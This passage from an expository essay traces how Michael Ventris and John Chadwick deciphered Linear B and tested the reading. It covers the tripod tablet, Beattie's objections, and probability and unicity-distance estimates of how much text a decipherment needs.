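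The sign is *qe*, an older form of the same word. Early Greek had a *kw* sound, which later became t, p or k depending on the sounds around it. Latin kept it, so Latin has *-que* for "and" and *quattuor* for "four", where the Greek of Athens has *te* and *tettares*. The apparent exception was therefore what a Greek text several centuries older than Homer should contain. Ventris, who had only learned Greek at school, did not know this.

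Ventris seems to have changed his mind within about two weeks. Nash finds no mention of the discovery in Ventris's letter to Emmett Bennett of 7 June, but on 18 June Ventris wrote to Bennett that he thought he had deciphered Linear B. By then he was reading sign 78 as *pe*, which has one of the later sounds that replaced *kw*. The Past's *Michael Ventris* quotes him telling Myres that the Greek solution "runs completely counter to everything I've said in the past". He announced the solution in a BBC radio talk on 1 July, when he had values for about two-thirds of the signs.

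### What came from outside the tablets

Analysis of the tablets alone could show that signs 30 and 06 shared a consonant, but not that the consonant was n. Ventris needed outside evidence for that, and he used several kinds.

The Cypriot signs were the most obvious source of sound values. Nikoloudis points out that in his first Work Note, Ventris avoided identifying Linear B signs with Cypriot ones merely because they looked alike. By 1952 he could test such resemblances, because a wrong value would have spread along the grid and the place names would probably not have appeared. Nash adds that Ventris was more confident about *na* because n is common in the endings of Etruscan adjectives and verbs. The value was correct, though the Etruscan reasoning was bad. The bad reasoning did no harm because the test didn't depend on where the value came from.

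In principle, Ventris could have found the two main names without any Cypriot signs. The February grid has signs 73 and 30 in one column, 70, 52 and 12 in another, and 30 and 52 in the same row. Both words end in 12. The names *a-mi-ni-so* and *ko-no-so* fit this pattern. *Mi* and *ni* share a vowel, as do *ko*, *no* and *so*, while *ni* and *no* share a consonant, and both names end in *so*.

If signs were spread evenly over five columns and fifteen rows, two unrelated words of these lengths with the same last sign would have these links in about one case in 1,875 (5 × 5 × 5 × 15). A dozen common place names make only 132 ordered pairs, and few of those pairs would share a last sign. A match would therefore have been quite good evidence even before anyone knew how any sign was pronounced.

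Ventris's decipherment would have been much harder without the names of Bronze Age towns that Greek writers still mentioned centuries later. Bennet estimates that scholars can identify about 400 place names in Linear B, but that perhaps fewer than 20 of them securely match a later name on a modern map. If the names Amnisos and Knossos had been forgotten, Ventris would have had to start from ordinary words, which requires a guess about the language.

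The spelling rules also came partly from outside the tablets. The extra vowel in *a-mi-ni-so* follows Cypriot practice, but the missing final s does not, and Ventris accepted it because it produced Greek. *Korwos* and the old genitives came from knowledge of Greek dialects. The Ugarit accounts were the least necessary, since they only supported what the words' positions in the lists already suggested.

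### Was Greek inevitable?

Ventris had long favored languages other than Greek. Palaima reports that he proposed Sumerian to Evans at fifteen and withdrew the idea at seventeen. His 1940 article instead proposed a relative of Etruscan, a theory scholars sometimes call "Pelasgian," after a Greek name for the people who lived in Greece before the Greeks. For the article, he compiled a long list of Etruscan names, split them into stems and endings, and worked out how a script like the Cypriot syllabary would spell them. He also found fourteen parallels between that syllabary and the Minoan scripts.

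Some of Ventris's own evidence counted against a link with Etruscan. Etruscan distinguishes gender in people's names but not in ordinary nouns, according to Nikoloudis, and by September 1951 Ventris had several pairs of masculine and feminine endings. He was still looking for Etruscan endings in March 1952.

Even the place names did not change his mind at first. In February he wrote to Myres about them, and on 26 April he told Bennett that he was "rather intrigued by AMNISOS for a-mi-ni-so". Only one other word fitted the pattern of signs, and he did not take it for the name. In the same letter he wrote "KNOSSOS?" beside *ko-no-so*, compared a word for a group of people with the Etruscan *cilth*, "land", and tentatively translated that word as "peasants" or "locals". So five weeks before Work Note 20, he had both names but was still explaining other words as Etruscan.

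Chadwick defends the decipherment by arguing that Ventris did not begin by assuming the language was Greek, but found "that the Greek solution was inescapable" when he followed up Work Note 20. Palaima blames Chadwick's account for the "myth of inevitability", but points out that Chadwick was writing after Ventris's death, when critics were attacking the decipherment.

The April letter partly supports both of them. It confirms Chadwick's main point, that Ventris did not start from Greek. It also shows that he did not give up Etruscan even when he had a good grid and two correct names. Greek became hard to avoid only when the adjectives, "boy", "total" and the genitives could all be read with the same values.

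Palaima accepts a narrower kind of inevitability, which Bennett had argued for in 1989. On this view, once Kober's work had convinced Ventris that the endings were inflections, and he had the full texts from Pylos and Knossos, he was bound to build a grid, and the grid would lead him away from the Pelasgian theory. This seems right, though the grid needed correct sounds before it could do so. Ventris got them partly by luck, because two signs that resembled Cypriot ones did share their sounds, and the clerks of Knossos often mentioned towns whose names survived.

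For some time, Ventris did not feel that the result was inescapable. On 28 July, four weeks after the broadcast, he wrote to Chadwick that every other day he was so doubtful that he would "almost rather it was someone else's".

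## Testing whether the reading was right

By July 1952 Michael Ventris could read some of the tablets as Greek, but he had chosen many of the sound values because they produced Greek words. Anyone who can adjust sixty-odd values and invent spelling rules along the way will get some sensible words out of almost any text. To rule out this kind of false success, a decipherer has to settle on the values and rules, then apply them to words that weren't used to choose them.

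According to Nikoloudis, Ventris described the last phase of the work as a check with new material. Ephron, an American cryptanalyst who tried in 1957 to decipher Linear B again from scratch, proposed a stricter rule in the paper *Mycenaean Greek*, that a clue that suggests a value can never also count as evidence for it. By this rule, the word for "total" counted as evidence, but the name Amnisos did not because it had supplied several of the values.

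### Chadwick's four days

John Chadwick heard Ventris's radio talk on 1 July. He had seen other decipherments fail and expected only vague resemblances to Greek. But he specialised in Greek dialects, and one of the words Ventris mentioned, *khrusoworgos*, "goldsmith", had a w that most later Greek had lost but that such an early dialect should have kept. Chadwick copied the latest grid from John Myres and began transcribing tablets. Within four days he had found twenty-three plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed.

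By itself the list was fairly weak evidence, since Chadwick was looking for Greek and the spelling rules were still flexible. Ephron later found that even values he had to discard produced quite a few Greek words. He concluded that finding Greek words did little to confirm a value, but that a value that produced none was almost certainly wrong.

The signs that Ventris had not yet placed were better evidence. Ventris and Chadwick independently filled some of the gaps with the same values. Ventris remarked that a court might think he had "pre-cooked the material". Chadwick thought that either the values were right or Ventris had planted the evidence, and that anyone who met Ventris could rule out the second. Another possible explanation is that two people looking for Greek will complete a half-read word in the same way, like two people with the same crossword. But wrong values should seldom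 produce Greek words with just one sign missing.

Chadwick also corrected the value of sign 55 from *se* to *nu*, which produced the name of the god Enualios next to those of Athena and Poseidon. Ventris replied that he had "a rooted objection to finding gods' names on the tablets", but admitted that "mistress Athena" looked too good to be true.

Ventris then compiled an "Experimental Vocabulary" of 553 words and names with possible Greek equivalents. Five years later Chadwick thought very few were wrong. Ventris and Chadwick could now read some complete entries. One from Pylos lists fourteen women, slaves (*do-e-ra*) of the priestess (*i-je-re-ja*), "on account of sacred gold" (*e-ne-ka ku-ru-so-jo i-je-ro-jo*). The Greek for "on account of" is *heneka*, and linguists had reconstructed an older form, *henweka*. The scribes should have spelled this 38-55-75-77, *e-nu-we-ka*, but the tablets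 repeatedly have 38-24-77, *e-ne-ka*. This was slight evidence against either the decipherment or the linguists' reconstruction. Chadwick thought the reconstruction was probably wrong, unless the word had lost its w for some special reason.

### The spelling rules

Ventris and Chadwick presented the decipherment in "Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives", which they finished in November 1952 and the *Journal of Hellenic Studies* published in 1953. The title did not claim a decipherment. The article gave values for sixty-five signs and marked seven as tentative. Later work showed that one value was completely wrong and a few needed small changes.

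The article also set out the rules by which the scribes fitted Greek into a script with no signs for single consonants:

| Greek sound | How the scribes wrote it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k, kh, g | With one set of signs, and the same for p, ph, b and for t, th | *ka-ko*, *khalkos*, "bronze" |
| r, l | With one set of signs | *tu-ri-so*, *Tulisos* |
| h | Usually not at all | *e-ne-ka*, *heneka* |
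| i after another vowel | Usually not at all | *po-me*, *poimen*, "shepherd" |
| l, m, n, r, s at the end of a syllable | Not at all | *pa-te*, *pater*, "father" |
| s before a consonant at the start of a word | Not at all | *ke-re-a₂*, *skelea*, "legs" |
| Two other consonants that begin a syllable | Both, the first with the vowel that follows | *ku-ru-so*, *khrusos*, "gold" |

The scribes also did not distinguish long vowels from short ones. To spell *khalkos*, a scribe dropped the l and the s, which close the syllables *khal* and *kos*, and wrote *ka-ko*. In *khrusos* the r does not close a syllable, so the scribe wrote it, and wrote the kh before it with the vowel that follows the r.

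Ventris and Chadwick had worked these rules out from words they had already recognised, which would worry a critic. Chadwick conceded this but said that the rules were "unexpected and unwelcome" and formed a coherent pattern. Greek words can end in only three consonants, n, r and s. The scribes left out all three, and they treated consonants at the end of a syllable inside a word in much the same way. One rule in the article, about w at the start of a word, was a mistake that came mostly from wrong etymologies in the dictionaries.

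More seriously, the article left out the grid as it stood before the signs had sounds, to save space, and did not follow the order of discovery. It gave the impression that Ventris had taken his values from Greek words and then checked them against the Cretan names, when he had done the opposite. Readers could not tell which words he had used to set the values and which he had used to test them, and Chadwick later regretted this.

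### Meanings and old word forms

Scholars already knew what kind of thing many words meant from their position on the tablets, and the readings agreed with this. On one tablet, the masculine form of the word for "slave", *do-e-ro*, goes with *pa-te*, "father", and the feminine form, *do-e-ra*, goes with *ma-te*, "mother". The signs 03-77-06, read as *pa-ka-na*, Greek *phasgana*, "swords", appear beside a picture of a sword. The words *ko-ru*, "helmet", and *pa-we-a*, "cloths", also appear beside matching pictures. Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked, because the picture taken for a helmet, for example, could have shown something else.

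The grammar was harder to explain away. Linguists had worked out what early Greek should look like by comparing later dialects and related languages, and many of these forms turned up on the tablets:

- "Bigger" in the plural is *meizous* in the Greek of Athens. Linguists had explained this as a contraction of a form ending in *-oes*, and the tablets have *me-zo-e*.
- "Fitted" in the neuter plural is *ararota* in later Greek. The t was a Greek innovation, and other languages pointed to an older ending with w and no t. The tablets have *a-ra-ru-wo-a*.
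- The dialect is closest to those of Arcadia and Cyprus, as scholars had predicted for the Mycenaeans.

Ventris knew only school Greek, so he was unlikely to have put these forms there without noticing. Some of them worried him. He could not find the word "the", which is very common in later Greek. Chadwick told him that the article was not yet fully developed even in Homer, and that he would have been "much more worried if you had found an article".

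### The tripod tablet

The best test of Ventris's values was a tablet, now numbered PY Ta 641, that Carl Blegen's team found in two pieces at Pylos on 4 and 10 June 1952, just after Ventris had sent out Work Note 20. Nobody could read it until it had been cleaned the following winter. In spring 1953 Blegen tried Ventris's values on it and wrote to him on 16 May, "Is coincidence excluded?" Ventris had set the values before either man could have consulted the tablet, and Blegen applied them himself.

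These are its nine entries, leaving out some further description of the tripods:

| Signs | Reading | Picture | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37-53-11-45 | *ti-ri-po-de* | Cauldron on three legs | 2 |
| 37-53-11 | *ti-ri-po* | Cauldron on three legs | 1 |
| 37-53-11 | *ti-ri-po* | Damaged | Lost |
| 78-05 | *qe-to* | Narrow-necked jar | 3 |
| 07-03 13-20-38 78-05-02-75 | *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | Pot with four handles | 1 |
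| 07-03-38 13-20-38 37-53-61-75-38 | *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | Pot with three handles | 2 |
| 07-03 13-40-36 78-05-02-75 | *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | Pot with four handles | 1 |
| 07-03 13-40-36 37-53-36-75 | *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | Pot with three handles | 1 |
| 07-03 13-40-36 08-52-75 | *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | Pot without handles | 1 |

*Ti-ri-po* is *tripos*, "tripod", with the *t* written using the vowel of the next syllable and the final *s* left out. *Ti-ri-po-de* is the dual, a form early Greek used for exactly two things, and it appears next to the number 2. *Di-pa* is *depas*, Homer's word for a kind of vessel, and *me-zo-e* and *me-wi-jo* mean "larger" and "smaller".

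The last word in each of the bottom five rows describes the handles, and all five descriptions match the pictures. In Greek, handles are "ears", and *-owes* means "-eared". "Three-eared" is *tri-* plus *-owes*, written *ti-ri-o-we*, or *ti-ri-jo-we* if the scribe also wrote the slight y sound after the i. *A-no-we* begins with *an-*, "without". *Qe-to-ro-we* begins with an old form of "four", which is *tetra-* in later Greek compounds.

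Part of this pattern is visible without knowing the sounds. The same word stands beside both four-handled pots, and signs 37-53 begin the words for things with three legs and things with three handles, so someone who could not pronounce any of the signs might have guessed that 37-53 meant "three". But if the sound values had been wrong, there would be no reason for those signs to spell the Greek for "three".

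L. R. Palmer, the professor of comparative philology at Oxford, pointed out another link that does not depend on the signs' sound values. On the tripod tablet, the word for "four" begins with sign 78, which Ventris had already identified as "and" from its position. The words for "and" and "four" also begin alike in later Greek and in Sanskrit (*ca* and *catur*). Chadwick did not think this conclusive by itself, since several related languages would pass the test, but it does exclude a great many others.

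The tablet also raised some problems. The first vowel of *di-pa* should be e, not i. *Me-zo-e* is a dual, but it also appears once with the number 1, probably because the scribe was already thinking of the next entry. No known Greek word fitted *qe-to*, although Bennett later suggested an early form of *pithos*, "storage jar". The descriptions of the tripods can be translated in several ways, and only one description, "with its legs burnt off", is fairly clear.

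The tablet persuaded people despite these problems. Emmett Bennett had told Ventris in July 1952 that he disliked the freedom Ventris had to supply missing consonants, and he was still wavering that autumn, but the tripod tablet convinced him. *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B* (Tracy 2018) gives Blegen and Sterling Dow of Harvard much of the credit for the decipherment's acceptance in North America. When Ventris showed a slide of the tablet at a congress in Copenhagen in August 1954, the audience applauded before he had spoken.

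### Horses, asses and foals

Arthur Evans had noticed and dismissed the word *po-lo*, "foal", on a tablet that was missing its left edge. In spring 1955 Chadwick spent a week at the museum in Heraklion, where the director, Nikolaos Platon, showed him trays of damaged fragments from the storerooms. One had half a horse's head at its broken edge. Chadwick cleaned it, took it to the case where Evans's tablet was on display, and found that it fitted.

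The new piece had the first word of each of the two lines. One was 28-32, *i-qo*, the old form of *hippos*, "horse". The other was 61-52, *o-no*, or *onos*, "ass". Chadwick described the join in a letter to Ventris on 7 April. *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence*, from the Cambridge Faculty of Classics, calls the join a dramatic confirmation of the decipherment. Platon had been publicly sceptical, but the join weakened his doubts.

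Critics asked why the asses looked just like the horses. Chadwick replied that the scribes probably had a standard sign for a horse and none for an ass, so they used the same picture for both and let the word show the difference. This is reasonable, but it means the picture confirms only that *o-no* is some animal of the horse family.

The new piece was good evidence even without *po-lo*, although two-sign words are also easy to match by chance. Sixty-five values give 65 × 65 = 4,225 possible two-sign words. If as many as twenty of them would have passed as Greek for some kind of horse or donkey, a random word would succeed about once in 211 tries, and two random words would both succeed about once in 45,000.

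Later finds gave similar results. A tablet dug up at Mycenae in 1957–58 lists women, including *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* and *te-o-do-ra*, which are the names Alexandra and Theodora. The word *a-sa-mi-to* turned up beside a long rectangular object, and Homer's word for a bathtub is *asaminthos*.

### Could the rules turn anything into Greek?

The main attack on the decipherment, A. J. Beattie's *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (1956), appeared in the journal that had published "Evidence". Beattie was the professor of Greek at Edinburgh and had taught Chadwick. He pointed out that nobody could tell whether Ventris had set the sign values using the same words that now read so well.

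Chadwick answered with a puzzle adapted from Palmer. Suppose an English message in cipher contains two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are *god, dog, go, do, good* and *odd*. It doesn't matter which word the decipherer started from, because a wrong guess about one would ruin the others. The tablets work the same way, though less neatly. If a decipherer had taken the values of three signs from *pa-ka-na*, "swords", the same *pa* would still have to work in *pa-i-to*, Phaistos, and the same *ka* in *ka-ko*, "bronze". Chadwick printed a list of eleven words in which every value occurred at least twice.

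The other objection was that the spelling rules allowed too many readings. By the critics' count, the sign *ka* can stand for as many as seventy syllables, including *ka*, *ga*, *kha*, *kai*, *kal*, *kas* and *kan*. A word of three such signs would then have 70 × 70 × 70 = 343,000 possible readings, and it would be surprising if none of them were Greek.

Chadwick replied that the real number is much smaller. Signs such as *mi* and *u* have far fewer readings than *ka*, and a choice for one sign limits the next. If *pa* in *pa-ka-na* stands for *phas*, the s is already in use and *ka* cannot be *sga*. The result must also be a real word that fits its place on the tablet. Readers of English similarly use context to choose between the two pronunciations of *row* or *tear*.

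Sceptics mocked the spelling rules by writing lines of Virgil's *Aeneid* in Linear B and "deciphering" them as Greek records, according to Times Higher Education's *The Canon*. The critic Young, quoted by Palaima, wrote in 1965 that this had become "a kind of parlour-game". He described an Oxford scholar who spelled the names of the Fellows at dinner in Ventris's syllables and turned them all into Greek gods. Palaima notes that Young didn't say who the Fellows were, and that Young's own name and those of several other critics don't produce any gods. He adds that the Cypriot syllabary has many of the same ambiguities, yet people wrote Greek in it for centuries. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Cypriot scribes wrote final consonants and so left less for the reader to work out.

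The game was a poor imitation of the decipherment because the player could accept any Greek word. On the tripod tablet, the pictures allow only a few words. A fair version would respell an English list of pots by the rules and check whether the Greek for "three-handled" appeared beside each three-handled pot.

Beattie also tested the readings against later Greek. He thought that three names in a list of spices, a third of the total, were misspelled, and that this was enough to discredit the rest. One was *ma-ra-tu-wo*, "fennel", where he expected *ma-ra-to*. But the longer spelling includes a w, a sound later Greek lost, so this spelling, at least, could be an older form.

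The objection does hold for many individual words. Chadwick estimated that at least 65 per cent, and more likely 75 per cent, of the complete words on the tablets are proper names, which usually have no meaning that a reader could check. When Beattie said that *qe-ra-di-ri-jo* could not be twisted into Greek, Chadwick suggested *Telandrios*, a name that appears in no surviving text but consists of three Greek elements. This showed that the word could be Greek, but Chadwick invented the name so easily that his answer rather supports Beattie's complaint. Even Ephron, who accepted Ventris's decipherment, called a large share of the published translations "imaginative nonsense".

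Other critics conceded more. In a 1964 book, Saul Levin applied a very strict test to each sign, and about half passed. According to Chadwick, the rest failed only for lack of evidence. Levin concluded that the tablets were partly in Greek and partly in another language.

Beattie accused Ventris of fraud, claiming that he had seen the tripod tablet before the decipherment. Blegen answered that the tablet was still being excavated when Ventris was writing Work Note 20, and was illegible for months afterwards. Beattie then suggested that Ventris had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it. *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B* (Thompson, 2019) records that Beattie never accepted the decipherment. *The Letter from Sinclair Hood to Trevor Bryce of 30th May 2012* (2022) discusses the scepticism that an archaeologist who had dug at Knossos still expressed sixty years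 after the announcement.

### How likely was chance?

In 1957 A. P. Treweek, an Australian classicist and former code-breaker, titled a paper on the decipherment "Chain reaction or house of cards?" Ventris had described a chain reaction, but if the sound values it produced supported only each other, they could all be wrong together.

Ventris had pointed to an eight-sign word on a Pylos tablet, *e-te-wo-ke-re-we-i-jo*, "son of Eteokles", a name known from Greek legend. He wrote that it came out of roughly 200 billion permutations, with values and rules that he had fixed beforehand. Beattie replied that "given 200 billion variations, anything may happen".

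Beattie's reply confuses the number of possible words with the number of acceptable ones. The more possible words there are, the less likely a random one is to be acceptable, unless the number of acceptable words grows as well. Ventris's total was cautious, since it corresponds to about twenty-six equally common signs (26 to the eighth power is roughly 209 billion). Even if a reader accepted a million different spellings as Greek names, a random eight-sign word would match one only about once in 200,000 tries. Beattie's objection would have been much stronger against short names.

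The same calculation works for the tripod tablet. A random four-sign word would be *qe-to-ro-we* about once in 65⁴, or 18 million, cases. If a thousand different spellings would have passed as Greek for "four-handled", the chance of a match is about one in 18,000 for that word alone, and the tablet has three handle words. These figures are rough because they assume that all signs are equally common, which they are not. Chadwick called the odds against the whole tablet "astronomical" and did not try to calculate them.

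Ephron's own attempt was a different kind of check. He had looked at "Evidence", thought it was nonsense and put it away. Then he counted how often each sign came at the beginning, middle and end of words, and compared the counts with those of Greek syllables. Once he found a way to line up the two sets of figures, the main part of the solution took him only days. Apart from small differences, his values disagreed with Ventris and Chadwick's for just one sign, 85, which the specialists were still printing as a number. The experiment was not entirely independent, because he had assumed that the language was Greek or something close to it, but he did not start from the grid or the Cretan names.

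Ephron could also be too strict. In samples of the same size, sign 23 occurred 5 times, twice at the beginning of a word and 3 times in the middle, and the Greek syllable *mu* occurred 4 times, once at the beginning and 3 times in the middle. Ephron tried *mu* but left the sign blank because he found too little other evidence, though scholars now accept *mu*.

### The signs nobody can read yet

Fourteen of the 87 syllabic signs still have no agreed sound value, according to Judson. Most of them are rare, which makes any proposed value hard to test. Ephron, for example, found sign 65 in only eleven words. From the usual proportions, he expected two-thirds of these to be names and only about 40 per cent of the rest to be recognisable as Greek, which leaves fewer than two useful words. That is too few to confirm a value, because two or three minor matches can easily happen by accident.

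Ephron thought sign 65 was *ju*. It usually came after i and never began a word, and *ju* was the only syllable with j that lacked a sign in his grid. Scribes usually spelled one place name *ri-jo-no* but also wrote it *ri-65-no* and *ri-u-no*, as if they had trouble with the sound. The word *i-65* occurs where "son" would make sense, and he found what looked like another form of the word, *i-je-we*, in an entry that would mean "to Drimios, son of Zeus: one gold bowl".

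He worked out how often three signs of these kinds would come together by accident:

1/15 × 1/124 × 1/11 = 1/20,460

He warned that this was not a true estimate, because a true one would also have to allow for all the other coincidences he would have accepted if this one had not turned up. Chadwick printed *ju* for sign 65 in his 1958 chart, but Judson still counts the sign as undeciphered.

Judson asks what kinds of sound are missing from the script. Five vowels and twelve consonants make 65 basic syllables, 59 of which have known signs. That leaves six syllables for the fourteen undeciphered signs, so at least eight of those signs must be something else. Judson (2025) calls these "extra" signs and describes two types. Some are more precise versions of a basic sign, like *a₂*, which stands only for *ha*, while the plain *a* can be either *a* or *ha*. Others replace two signs, like *dwe*,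 which a scribe could also spell *de-we* or *du-we*.

The known extra signs show which values are plausible for the unknown ones. The groups Judson examines include diphthongs such as *ai* and *au*, consonants followed by w, as in *two* and *nwa*, and consonants followed by y. She then looks at an unread sign's shapes, the words it appears in, and whether the scribes inherited it from Linear A or invented it for Greek. This usually gives a short list of possible values.

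A new tablet could settle some of them. Chadwick mentions one from Pylos on which the scribe used the sign *dwo* for *duo*, "two", and wrote the number 2 after it.

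## Which regularities did the work, and how much text they need

Ventris needed outside evidence to assign sounds to the signs on his grid. The following argument shows that he would have needed it even if he had placed every sign correctly, and gives a way to measure how much he needed.

### Why the grid could not name its sounds

Suppose someone has a perfect grid, with signs 30, 52, 24 and 06 in the n row and signs 37 and 05 in the t row. If they swap the two consonants, *ko-no-so* becomes *ko-to-so*, and many other words on the tablets change too. But everything Kober and Ventris counted stays the same. Sign 52 still appears in the same words, next to the same signs, and still replaces 30 in the same inflected forms. The same is true if they swap the vowels of two columns. So the distribution of the signs gives no evidence for one labelling over another.

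With fifteen consonant rows and five vowel columns, the number of possible labellings is

15! × 5! = 1,307,674,368,000 × 120, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴

(The row of plain vowels isn't part of this count, because those signs give themselves away by how often they begin words.)

General knowledge about speech could reduce this number. If a decipherer could correctly sort the rows into the five most common consonants, the five rarest and the five in between, and also knew the exact order of the vowels by frequency, each row would still have five possible consonants, leaving 5! × 5! × 5! = 1,728,000 labellings. This assumption is generous, because languages differ a great deal in which sounds they use most, and Hawaiian has no s. A script can also distort the frequencies. The scribes of Linear B left out every s at the end of a word, so s is rarer on the tablets than it was in speech.

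The few outside facts that Ventris used in Work Note 20 were more useful because they named particular rows and columns:

| Outside knowledge added | Rows named | Columns named | Labellings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cypriot *na* and *ti* | n, t | a, i | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Amnisos | m, s | o | 8.0 × 10⁷ |
| Knossos | k | | 7.3 × 10⁶ |

Seven million labellings are still possible in the last row, but by then Ventris had the sounds of most of the signs he needed to recognise a Greek adjective.

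Claude Shannon described the same limit for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another letter throughout the message. If a cryptanalyst intercepts the word XYYX, it could be *noon*, *deed* or *peep*, but not *fish*. Shannon called the set of messages that fit such a pattern a "residue class", and showed that the interceptor learns only which class the message belongs to. The messages in that class keep the relative probabilities they had before the interception. Someone who knows that the message is in English can use those probabilities, and may guess that *noon* is the most likely of the three, but someone who has no idea what language it is in has no basis for choosing.

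### How much text is enough

Shannon also worked out roughly how long a message must be before only one solution is plausible. He called this length the unicity distance:

N ≈ H(K) / D

If all keys are equally likely, H(K) is the logarithm of the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, or how much the letters constrain each other. In English, for example, the u after a q adds no information. Shannon estimated D for English at about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, half the maximum information a letter could carry in a 26-letter alphabet.

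A substitution cipher has 26! possible keys. Shannon's paper gives the base-10 logarithm of this number as about 20 and the unicity distance, the length at which a message usually has only one solution, as about 30 letters. The logarithm is actually 26.6, so the distance is about 38. Both distances fit Shannon's observation that a 15-letter message usually has many solutions and a 50-letter message usually has one.

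We can make the same estimate for Linear B, treating it as a cipher with 65 signs for 65 known syllables. The logarithm of 65! is 90.9. If the language is as redundant as English, D is half the logarithm of 65, or about 0.91, and

N ≈ 90.9 / 0.91 ≈ 100 signs

This estimate is probably too low, because most words on the tablets are names, which are hard to predict. If 70 per cent of the text had no redundancy, the distance would rise to about 330 signs. The spelling rules would raise it further, because a decipherer has to work them out too. But the roughly 700 different words in print in 1948, mostly three or four signs long, already contained some 2,400 signs.

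By this estimate, someone who knew the language would have had enough text years before the decipherment. Ephron's later attempt is consistent with this, since he assumed Greek and found the main part of the solution within days. But the formula doesn't measure how much work a solution takes, because Shannon assumed that the cryptanalyst had unlimited time and staff.

Not knowing the language adds little to the amount of text needed, provided the right language is on a list of candidates and the decipherer knows its statistics. Shannon pointed out that a cryptanalyst who doesn't know which type of cipher a message uses can treat the type as part of the key. In the same way, a choice between 1,000 languages would add three decimal digits to the key, and the decipherer would need three or four more signs. For a lost language with no known relatives, nobody can calculate D. Linear A is probably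 in this position. Its tablets from Hagia Triada alone have about 2,000 signs, far more than the unicity distance, and scholars still cannot read it.

A decipherer with a perfect grid has to choose among 1.6 × 10¹⁴ labellings instead of 65! keys. The logarithm of the number of labellings is only 14.2, so the distance falls to about 16 signs, or four or five words. Ventris needed hundreds of words to build the grid, but he could build it without knowing the language. Once he had it, he needed very little text to test a language.

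### The right language and the wrong one

Around 1950 the German scholar Ernst Sittig tried to find the sounds of Linear B signs from their frequencies. Some inscriptions in the Cypriot syllabary are in a language other than Greek, and Sittig assumed this language was related to the one on the tablets. He counted how often each Cypriot sign occurred and looked for Linear B signs of similar frequency and shape. He considered fourteen identifications certain, but according to Chadwick only three were right.

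If Sittig had assigned the sounds at random, he would probably have got none right, so three is better than chance. The shapes of the signs alone could explain this, since John Myres, who relied on resemblances to Cypriot signs, got eleven out of thirty-two right or nearly right. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the frequencies helped Sittig.

Chadwick liked Sittig's idea of matching frequencies and gave two reasons why it failed. The languages Sittig compared were unrelated, and he had too little text for accurate frequencies. Chadwick thought the method could be valuable if there was no doubt about the language or the spelling rules. Ephron also matched frequencies, but compared them with Greek, and succeeded.

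Brent Davis's more recent experiment in *Investigations into the Language(s) behind Cretan Hieroglyphic and Linear A* shows how a match with the right language differs from a match with the wrong one. Davis treated the Cypriot syllabary as if nobody could read it. He chose ten Cypriot signs that resemble signs in both Linear A and Linear B, and listed sixty different pairs of them that occur side by side in Cypriot words. He then counted how many of these pairs also occur in Linear A and in Linear B. Every language restricts which syllables can follow each other, so two scripts that record the same language should share more pairs.

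| Cypriot pairs compared with | Pairs found, out of 60 | Average after shuffling | Shuffles that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear B | 52 | 47.4 | 2.3% |
| Linear A | 30 | 31.2 | 72% |

The last two columns come from a million trials in which Davis shuffled the matches between the signs at random. As in the relabelling argument, shuffling makes no difference to the Cypriot texts by themselves, but it changes how well they fit a second set of texts. With the unshuffled matches, Linear B, which records Greek, fits better than it does in almost all the shuffles, while Linear A fits no better than chance.

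A score of 52 out of 60 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Linear B texts contain 78 of the 100 possible pairs, so even a wrong match would score about 47. Davis also used the whole modern collection of Linear B texts, which Sittig did not have. But the method needs no sound values, so it could have suggested that the language was Greek before anyone could read the script.

### What would have failed without each regularity

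Most of the analysis depended on the word dividers. Without them Ventris could not have counted how often each sign began a word, recognised the ending that means "and", or compared the ends of related words. Cypriot scribes did not always separate words. Davis quotes the spelling *to-na-ra-ku-ro-ne* for *ton arguron*, "the silver", where the sign *na* combines the n of one word with the a of the next. A decipherer who found the same noun elsewhere, beginning with the sign *a*, might wrongly connect the two signs.

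Dividers can be partly reconstructed from the order of the signs, at least in one case. The signs on the Phaistos Disc are divided into groups by incised lines, and Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, used patterns from one face to try to predict where the lines fall on the other. Their method scored a place with a line higher than a place without one 76 per cent of the time in one test and 86 per cent in the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is impressive for such a short text, but Kober and Ventris would have had trouble comparing endings if a large share of the words had been cut in the wrong place.

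The small number of signs mattered because the links between signs had to recur. The texts in print in 1948 contained about 2,400 signs in total, so each of the ninety different signs occurred about 27 times on average. In a script with 1,500 different signs, each would have occurred fewer than two times on average, and Kober could not have found the same alternation in several words. An alphabet would have been easier still. It writes a stem consonant with the same letter in every form of the word, so a decipherer would not need a grid.

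Word endings that began in the middle of a sign gave the best evidence for shared consonants. If Ventris had relied only on the scribes' variant spellings and corrections, he would have put many signs in the wrong rows. Linear A offers much less material for a grid because, as Kober noticed, few of its words seem to share a stem.

Without the formulas, pictures and sums in the lists, Ventris would have had little basis for the vowel columns and no known meanings to check his readings against. Chadwick thought such clues might in some cases be enough to understand a text without knowing the sound of a single sign. But repetition helps only up to a point. The tablets were more informative than the Etruscan epitaphs because their formulas stayed the same while the names, goods and numbers changed.

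The place names and the Greek language are harder to separate, because the names led Ventris to Greek. Without them, a decipherer could still have guessed that the language was Greek, as Ephron did. If Greek had been lost and the names had survived, Ventris would have had *a-mi-ni-so*, *ko-no-so* and the sounds of about a dozen signs. He could have sounded out parts of many words but understood almost none of them, as with Etruscan. So the names were a very convenient way to start, but the decipherment needed a known relative of the language.

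### Programs that repeat single steps

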